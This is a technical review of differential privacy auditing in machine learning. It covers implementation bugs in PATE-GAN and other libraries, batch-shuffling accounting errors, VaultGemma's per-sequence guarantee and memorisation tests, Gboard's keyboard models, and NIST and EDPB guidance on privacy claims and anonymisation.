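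Detecting large values of ε takes many runs. Even a test that never makes a mistake needs about 11,000 runs on each dataset to show that ε is at least 8. Some auditors save computing time by testing many canaries in a single training run and guessing which ones were included. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, decided against these methods because they give bounds on DP-SGD that are too loose.

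An audit can show, at a chosen confidence level, that a privacy claim is false, but it cannot prove that one is true. A low bound on the privacy loss may only mean that the membership test was weak, and an audit tries only a few pairs of neighbouring datasets. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) adds that random sampling can miss a failure that happens in only 0.01% of runs.

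Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues still recommend audits as a check on the whole training pipeline, especially when ε is around 10 and the guarantee is weak on its own. To audit a user-level guarantee, they suggest including at least as many copies of each canary as the number of records one user may contribute.

### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN trains many teacher discriminators on separate shares of the data and releases only noisy counts of their votes. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) audits six open-source versions of the method. Three come from members of the team that invented it: the 2019 release, a 2021 update and a version in the library synthcity. The others come from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and SmartNoise, a library for differentially private data analysis.

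Every version used ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the attacks used only the synthetic samples. In one attack, the dataset held four copies of the record (0, 0, 0), the target was (1, 1, 1), and the test counted how often each possible record appeared in the samples. The other attack used real medical records of 858 patients, with an unusual patient as the target, and compared simple statistics of the synthetic data, such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. Each attack on each version used 1,000 models trained with the target and 1,000 trained without it, for a total of 24,000 models.

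Both attacks measured an ε far above 1 for all six versions. The true values may be higher, because the final test used only 400 models from each side, and with so few runs even a perfect attack cannot show an ε above about 4.7.

The attack on patient records is more worrying because it used ordinary data and had access to only the synthetic samples. Earlier audits of other private generators needed artificial worst-case data and access to the model's internals to get tight bounds.

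Ganev and colleagues then read the code and found 19 privacy violations, along with five other bugs.

| Error | Versions affected |
|---|---|
| No teachers at all: one discriminator trains on all the data, and nothing tracks the privacy loss | 2019 release, Turing |
| Teachers do not train on separate shares | 2019 release, 2021 update, synthcity, Turing |
| Mistake in the privacy accountant | synthcity, Borealis, SmartNoise |
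| Column ranges taken directly from the private data | 2019 release, 2021 update, synthcity, Borealis |
| Wrong type or amount of noise | 2019 release, 2021 update, Turing |
| Wrong use of δ when setting the noise | 2019 release, Turing |
| Exact private label counts used to generate samples | 2019 release |

Some of these are small mistakes with large effects. The 2021 update has an indexing bug that gives every teacher the same share of the data, so one record can change all the votes. It also adds noise of size λ instead of 1/λ, which makes the noise a million times too small at the audit's setting of λ = 0.001. The 2019 release uses Python's ^ symbol to raise a number to a power, but that symbol compares binary digits, so 10 ^ 2 gives 8 instead of 100.

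The accountants in the Borealis and SmartNoise versions omit a logarithm and overestimate ε. This should make training stop too early, which reduces accuracy but does not weaken privacy. Ganev and colleagues list no other violation for SmartNoise, so their list does not explain why SmartNoise's samples leaked far more than ε = 1 allows.

They suspect that the published privacy analysis of PATE-GAN is itself flawed. It differs from PATE's analysis by a factor of two and omits one of the conditions in PATE's theorem. The published ε is also calculated from the private votes, with no noise added to the ε. They did not settle whether the analysis is correct, so even a faithful implementation of PATE-GAN may not satisfy its stated ε.

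The bugs may also have inflated the method's accuracy. When Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic data, none of the six versions reproduced the original paper's results. The 2019 release fell short by about 25% on average, but by only 3% once they let it copy the exact label counts from the private data. On a dataset of card payments, that change raised its score from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.876, close to the published 0.874.

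Ganev and colleagues reported the errors to the developers in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. The synthcity and SmartNoise libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Shuffled batches reported as random ones

The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that batches are drawn independently at random. Drawing them this way is slow for large datasets and produces batches of different sizes, so many developers instead shuffle the data, split it into equal batches and go through them in order, but still report the ε for independent draws.

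Shuffling can give an observer more information than drawing records independently, because every record appears exactly once in each pass through the data. With independent draws, a record misses a given pass about 37% of the time. Suppose every batch holds 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1 to the sum. Before noise is added, a batch without the target sums to −100. The batch with the target sums to −98 if the target contributes +1, and to −99 if the auditor has replaced it with a blank. The auditor does not know which batch to look at, so the test adds up the evidence over every batch that could contain the target.

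Annamalai and colleagues ran this test on a simplified version of DP-SGD without a neural network. For one pass of 100 batches with a noise multiplier σ of 1, the accounting for independent draws gives ε = 0.73, but the audit measured at least 4.01. With σ = 1.5, the accounting gives 0.30 and the audit measured at least 1.44.

They then audited 101 combinations of settings from two published projects on private image classifiers and language models. One project stated that it shuffled its data but reported ε for independent draws. The other did not mention shuffling, but its code used a standard PyTorch tool that shuffles. About two thirds of the settings leaked substantially more than the claimed ε allows. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

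| Dataset | Noise multiplier σ | Claimed ε | Audited lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 photographs | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI questions and answers | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat conversations | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These audits disprove the claimed values of ε, which must hold for any data. They do not measure how much the published models leak, because the auditor chose every record's gradient. On real pictures of clothing, with a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100, an auditor who chose every gradient measured an ε of 4.06. An auditor who chose the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches measured about 3.5. An auditor who chose only the target's gradient measured less than 1, and so would not have detected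 the violation.

Faulty shuffling widens the gap. Some software shuffles only a small part of the data at a time, or splits the data into batches and then shuffles the batches. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 for correct shuffling, 0.29 for shuffling within groups of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 for shuffling whole batches. Annamalai and colleagues found batching before shuffling in 290 public code files for non-private training, about 2.6% of the files they compared.

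Adding noise without correct accounting therefore also fails to meet the standard. The developers of these models clipped the gradients and added the noise they had planned, but they reported an ε calculated for a different way of drawing batches. They could avoid this by drawing batches independently, or by using an analysis that covers the way they actually draw them.

### Samples, internal values and source code

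An audit can also give a false impression of safety because the auditor sees too little. MST and AIM, two widely used generators of tabular data, add noise to counts, such as the number of people in each age group, and then build synthetic records that match the noisy counts. Earlier audits of both at a claimed ε of 1 had measured an ε of zero.

Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, trained 10,000 models, half on ten identical records and half on those records plus a different one. Their test used both the synthetic records and the noisy counts inside the model. They measured the leak with μ, the parameter of a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. This variant requires that detecting a person's record be at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of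 1 and their centres are μ apart.

The noise in the models implied μ = 0.45, and the audit measured at least 0.43. An attacker starting with even odds could be right at most 58.9% of the time at μ = 0.45 and 58.5% at μ = 0.43, so the audit found almost all the leakage that the proof permits. The earlier lower bounds were zero largely because auditors had set the test's threshold badly, so that it flagged too many runs without the record.

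This audit fixed in advance which counts the models would use, whereas AIM normally chooses them from the data. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) audits a variant of AIM, including that choice. It uses 10,000 models and compares tests on the samples, the internal values, and both.

Outsiders usually have only a generator's samples. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes an audit that needs only those samples and does not depend on how the generator works. Such audits can still measure much less leakage than the worst-case theory allows. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) found this gap using practical attacks on Private Evolution, a method in which a public model proposes synthetic samples and noisy votes based on the private data select among them. The gap was narrower for datasets of highly random, made-up records.

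#### An audit of a federated GAN

*VFLGAN* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a GAN for organisations that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a hospital. Each organisation keeps its own generator and discriminator, and its discriminator sends intermediate features to a shared discriminator on a server. A second version adds Gaussian noise and has an (ε, δ)-differential privacy guarantee.

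Yuan and colleagues argue that real datasets rarely contain the worst-case record that differential privacy guards against. Their audit estimates the leak for any real record the data holder chooses, by testing how well an attacker can tell from the synthetic data whether that record was used in training. This helps a hospital worried about a particular patient, but the result covers only the records the hospital tests. An audit of synthetic data also does not test what the server could learn from the features it receives during training.

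*VFLGAN-TS* (2024) extends the design to data that change over time, such as sensor readings. Its audit found that the version with noise leaked significantly less. It also found negligible leakage for some outliers, because the GAN had failed to learn them. An auditor who targeted one of those outliers would measure little leakage even if the model leaked other patients' records. Finding the most vulnerable record remains an open problem.

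#### Checking the code directly

An auditor with the source code can check a program without thousands of training runs. Cebere and colleagues run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset, forcing those steps to return the same outputs and the rest of the program to use the same random numbers. If anything else changes between the two runs, the program has used the private data without protection.

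The tool also compares the inputs to each noise step. Suppose a program doubles a count of records and then adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With datasets of three and four records, the inputs are 6 and 8, which differ by 2, so the program adds half as much noise as it should.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine applied two noisy steps to the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, but counted only one, so the total privacy loss was 2ε. A SmartNoise function capped extreme values but mistakenly computed its result from the uncapped data. In synthcity's version of another generator, PrivBayes, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero.

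Opacus, the standard PyTorch library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the dataset when scaling its updates. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added record, the size is private, although this matters mainly for small datasets. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The tool found no violations in several other programs, including JAX-Privacy's DP-SGD.

Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych used the dpmm library for their tight audit. When the user does not state the range of possible values in each column, dpmm's AIM takes it from the private data, so a single unusually large value can change the range. This finding is compatible with the tight audit, which tested only whether the noise matched the claimed guarantee in one restricted configuration.

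### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025, NIST invited outsiders to attack federated models trained on soybean genes. Four clients had each trained a network to predict the colour of a plant's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. Some models had no differential privacy, and others had it at ε = 200 or ε = 10. The attacker played a dishonest server that could query each client's model and worked with one of the clients. The attacker had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

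In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), de Carvalho Bertoli describes the attack that scored highest on the models without differential privacy and those with ε = 200. The attack combines seven membership tests with the model's error on each record. He also ran it and a simplified version of LiRA on one client with 13 members and 103 non-members, and simulated federated training to measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

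| | No differential privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge records assigned correctly (guessing: about 26) | 53.4 | 38.4 | 24.7 |
| Members found at a 1% false positive rate, combined attack | 46.2 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Members found at a 1% false positive rate, simplified LiRA | 92.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the simulated federated model (guessing: about 25) | about 93 | 80–85 | 16–47 |

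At ε = 200, the guarantee rules out practically nothing, yet the noise weakened the attacks considerably. An evaluator who used only the simplified LiRA would have concluded that the models were safe, but the combined attack still found four of the 13 members.

The counts are too small for a useful audit of ε. Finding 4 of 13 members with one false positive among 103 non-members gives a lower bound on ε of about 3.5, which drops to about 0.5 after allowing for sampling error. The combined attack's lead over the next-best entry at ε = 200 was also not statistically significant.

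At ε = 10, no attack did clearly better than guessing, but in the simulation the model learned little or nothing, which may partly explain why the attacks failed. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that these clients would have to choose between a model that leaks at ε = 200 and one that barely works at ε = 10.

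## Released models, official guidance and the cost in quality

Noise harms a model less when it learns from more data, because each record contributes a smaller share of every update. Google took advantage of this with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it trained on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text and released for anyone to download. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ that covers the model's training from the first step.

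### VaultGemma

The team trained with DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, using a noise multiplier of 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. Noise of that size in a billion coordinates forms a vector about 19,000 times the clipping length, which is the maximum length of one sequence's gradient. Dividing by the batch size reduces the noise to about 4% of the clipping length. With a batch of 500 sequences, it would be almost 40 times the clipping length and would overwhelm the signal.

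Batches this large need a lot of computing power, and the team used 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, noise also makes training less stable. The team avoided the mismatch that auditors found in projects that shuffled their data. Its software drew each batch at random, padded or cut it to a fixed size, and calculated ε for that procedure. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

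The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 1B is a recent Google model of similar size, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C, harder school science questions | about 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
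| ARC-E, easier school science questions | about 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA, social situations | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

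Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is fair, if slightly generous. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six benchmarks they share, but by less than a point on two of them. It does little better than guessing on the harder science questions, and always answering "yes" would score about 62% on BoolQ. GPT-2's ARC-C score is oddly high, above even Gemma 3's, so that score is a poor basis for comparison.

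VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on factual questions, which often depend on details that appear in few documents. Clipping and noise are meant to suppress such details. Some of the gap also arises because VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe and trained on shorter stretches of text.

#### A guarantee for each sequence

The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. One sequence can hold several short documents, and a long document can fill several sequences. The same document could also appear up to seven times in the training mixture, with each copy counted as a separate unit.

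For a group of k units, ε becomes kε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A one-sequence document that appears seven times therefore has a guarantee of ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. On the published figures alone, somebody whose writing fills 13 sequences, about 10,000 words, has no guarantee, because the calculated δ exceeds 1.

The value of δ is also about one divided by the number of sequences (13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion), whereas the usual advice is to keep it far below that. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues also give no privacy account for the smaller training runs they used to choose the settings.

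#### Two memorisation tests

Sinha and colleagues sampled about a million pieces of training text, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed errors in 10% of the tokens. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

A random sample consists mostly of text that appears once, which the guarantee protects best. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested text that appears at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection. They kept the 14,460 passages whose opening has only one possible continuation in that collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's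 rate rose to 9.8%.

Some of those completions may have been predictable from the opening, but at least one was not. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 apparently random characters, VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing it is about one in 10²⁴, so the hash must have appeared in the training data, presumably many times. This does not violate the guarantee, which gives little protection to text repeated that often.

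Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people whose details were on the public web. The researchers caution that they cannot confirm memorisation without access to the training data, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers have since worked on private fine-tuning, the subject of *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a 2026 conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues.

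### Keyboard models trained on phones

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, predicts the next word with small models that learn from what people type. In 2022, Brendan McMahan and Abhradeep Thakurta described the first of these models with a formal privacy guarantee. The Spanish model had 1.3 million weights and was trained over 2,000 rounds in six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Its guarantee of ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ covers everything one phone contributed.

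Phones can take part in training only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so a server cannot sample them at random as DP-SGD's accounting assumes. Gboard instead uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise that is correlated between rounds. Part of the noise added in one round cancels noise from earlier rounds, so the error in the running total of updates grows slowly. The privacy proof does not rely on random sampling, but it requires a limit on how often each phone takes part. For the Spanish model, the limit was once every 24 hours.

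By early 2024, Google had launched more than thirty such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at the same δ. Each figure covers everything typed on one phone, whereas VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers one sequence, so these guarantees are stronger than they look by comparison. For an author with five sequences in the training data, VaultGemma's ε rises to 10, which is higher than the Spanish model's ε for a whole phone.

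Gboard's guarantee protects people from anyone who sees the finished models, and the server adds the noise. Some of the later models also use a cryptographic protocol that hides each phone's update from the server.

### Public data as a head start

Developers of most private models start with a model already trained on public data and apply DP-SGD only while adapting it to the private records. The model can already handle grammar, or recognize edges and textures, so it needs fewer noisy steps.

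Choosing the public data well also helps. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses part of the privacy budget to find the best mixture of 16 kinds of public text. The researchers then adapted a language model with 355 million weights to emails from the energy company Enron, with each user as the unit of privacy. At ε = 1, the method lowered perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, by about 13% compared with an equal mixture. Because of memory limits, they could privately train only the last two layers and the output layer.

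Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised the reliance on public pretraining in a 2024 position paper. They argue that text on the open web may contain private information, since people post for one audience and may not expect a model to repeat their words to another. Calling the adapted model "private" then misleads anyone whose data was in the pretraining set. They also object that common benchmarks use private data that closely resembles the public data, which makes the method look better than it would on, for example, medical records. If the best pretrained models are too large to run locally, people may have to send their data to someone else's servers.

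One reason Sinha and colleagues give for training VaultGemma privately from the beginning is that private fine-tuning cannot erase what a model has already memorised. But their approach made the model much less accurate, and it treats all 13 trillion tokens as if they needed protection. If a hospital's patients never appeared in the public data, privately fine-tuning a better pretrained model would protect their records just as well, provided that the privacy unit is a patient.

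### Private image generators

Public pretraining matters even more for images. In a 2023 paper, Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained diffusion models on ImageNet, a public photograph collection, then fine-tuned them with differential privacy on CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier trained on the resulting synthetic photographs reached 88.0% accuracy on real ones, compared with 51.0% for the best earlier method. On microscope images of lymph nodes, which look nothing like ImageNet, the same approach reached 91.1%, compared with 96.5% for the best result from real training images. Pretraining can therefore help even when the public and private images are quite different, though it is not guaranteed to.

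*DPImageBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Chen Gong and colleagues, supports this caution. They compared eleven private image generators, including GANs and diffusion models, on nine datasets, and found that public pretraining does not always help, because its benefit depends on how similar the public images are to the private ones. They also found that, when ε is small, methods that add noise to a short summary of the images do better than those that add it to a large network's gradients.

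Gong and colleagues also found an error in how earlier researchers had scored these methods. Many trained several classifiers on the synthetic images and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the private test set. This overstates quality and uses private data without counting the privacy loss.

GANs can still compete on simple images such as handwritten digits, where the improved DPGAN came close to a diffusion model. For photographs, the strongest published results come from pretrained diffusion models, so a GAN makes sense mainly where its small size matters, such as on a client's device.

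### What NIST asks of a claim

Developers choose the unit of privacy, the noise and the accounting, so two products can both be differentially private and protect people very differently. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database, which differential privacy does not guarantee.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the things to check as a pyramid. Each level depends on the ones below it, so checking ε alone is not enough. The top level contains ε and the unit of privacy, the middle contains the algorithm and its implementation, and the base contains the trust model, the security of the raw data and how the data holder collected it.

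The guidelines also describe common mistakes, which Near and colleagues call privacy hazards. One is setting the unit of privacy smaller than a person when each person contributes many records. Another is generating noise with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can reveal the true answer. The table applies the main questions to two of the released models.

| Question | VaultGemma | Gboard's first Spanish model |
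|---|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | 2 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 and 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What is one unit? | A sequence of 1,024 tokens | Everything one phone contributed |
| Where is the raw data? | With Google | On the phone |
| Who sees updates without noise? | Google | Google's server |

An evaluator would ask the same questions about a scheme for sharing part of a GAN, but PS-FedGAN has no ε to evaluate.

NIST published its guidelines, SP 800-226, as advice and does not certify products against them. Near and colleagues describe them as a first step towards a standard that would set acceptable parameters and make certification possible. Until that standard exists, citing SP 800-226 shows only that a developer knows which questions to answer.

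### What ε = 8 is worth

Practitioners have not agreed on how large ε may be. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people deploying differential privacy and found little consensus on how to choose it. In 2019 they proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their values. The US Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for people in the 2020 redistricting data and a further 2.47 for housing units.

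The case against a value such as ε = 8 follows from the definition. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, an attacker who starts with even odds could in principle become 99.97% certain that a record was in the data. A data holder who publishes at ε = 8 every year will also soon have no meaningful limit on total privacy loss.

Defenders of larger ε values reply that a single ε describes only one point of the guarantee. A long training run with enough noise in each step leaks roughly as much as one release with Gaussian noise, and the limits on that leakage are much tighter than the single ε implies. The table shows the limits calculated from the single ε and from the Gaussian comparison, for δ = 10⁻⁵.

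| ε | Attacker's best accuracy from even odds, using ε alone | The same, for Gaussian noise | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, using ε alone | The same, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | no limit | 8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 84% | no limit | 14% |

The Gaussian figures are more reassuring, but at ε = 8 an attacker could still identify one member in twelve with very few false alarms. These figures are upper limits for the strongest possible attacker, who may know every other record. Weaker attackers do worse, and in tests DP-SGD has withstood attacks that beat other defences, even with an ε too large to give a practically meaningful guarantee.

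How much protection remains also depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Suppose a model that has never seen someone's nine-digit identity number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. At ε = 8, training on that number can raise the chance to at most about one in 335,000, plus δ. For a fact with only two possible values, such as whether someone has a disease, the same ε guarantees very little protection. A data holder who worries mainly about a model repeating account numbers can therefore justify ε = 8 for a whole person's data. Hiding someone's participation in an addiction programme would require a smaller ε, or strong evidence from audits to support ε = 8.

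Developers who rely on large values are therefore relying partly on experiments, and they should publish those experiments along with ε.

### Is a private model anonymous?

Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page advertises that the model "Helps ensure privacy compliance". In the European Union, the most consequential question is whether a model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The national authorities that enforce the GDPR coordinate their views through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

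According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining that data through queries, deliberately or by accident. In judging both, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

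The board does not set a target ε for developers. It treats the choice of training method as evidence, along with documentation and tests. EDPB (2025) slides list the attacks that authorities may ask about, including membership inference, reconstruction and regurgitation (repeating training text word for word). Differential privacy limits all of these for the unit it protects, so a per-person guarantee with a small ε would be strong evidence. VaultGemma's per-sequence guarantee would be weaker evidence, because one person's data can be spread over many sequences.

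The newest text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted as a draft in July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. The draft counts data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link records to other data about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from the data. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis.

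The inference test closely resembles differential privacy. One way to apply it is to run the anonymisation process A twice, once on the original dataset D and once on D′, which leaves out a person's records, and see whether the inference about that person works equally well. A footnote writes this as a comparison of A(D) with A(D′), and D and D′ are neighbouring datasets in the definition of differential privacy. As with the smoker in Dwork's example, a conclusion that would follow without the person's data does not count against the release.

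The draft sets no numerical tolerance for "equally well", whereas differential privacy sets one through ε. At ε = 0.1 a person's records barely change the chance that an inference succeeds, but at ε = 2 they could raise it from 10% to 74%. That is only an upper limit, so the developer would have to show by testing that the real change is much smaller. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the draft does not specify when to use differential privacy or any other technique.

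The board also considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. A successful attack on one person can be enough for a dataset to fail this test, unless the attacker cannot tell which of many guesses is correct. Defences that work well only on average could therefore fail it.

In another respect, the board's approach is more flexible than differential privacy, because it can treat the same data as anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, depending on what each can obtain. A hospital that publishes a generator but keeps its discriminator private could therefore argue that the generator is anonymous for outsiders, even without a value of ε. It would have to show that outsiders cannot extract patients' data from the generator and are not reasonably likely to obtain the discriminator.

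That argument would depend on the hospital's security. The EDPB gives little weight to contractual promises alone and expects developers to consider leaks, hackers and better attacks in the future. If a breach exposes information that the claim of anonymity relied on, the developer must reassess the released data. In PS-FedGAN, one stolen seed could force a client to reassess every discriminator that an eavesdropper had recorded. A discriminator trained with differential privacy would keep its guarantee after the same theft, as long as the client had deleted the noise.
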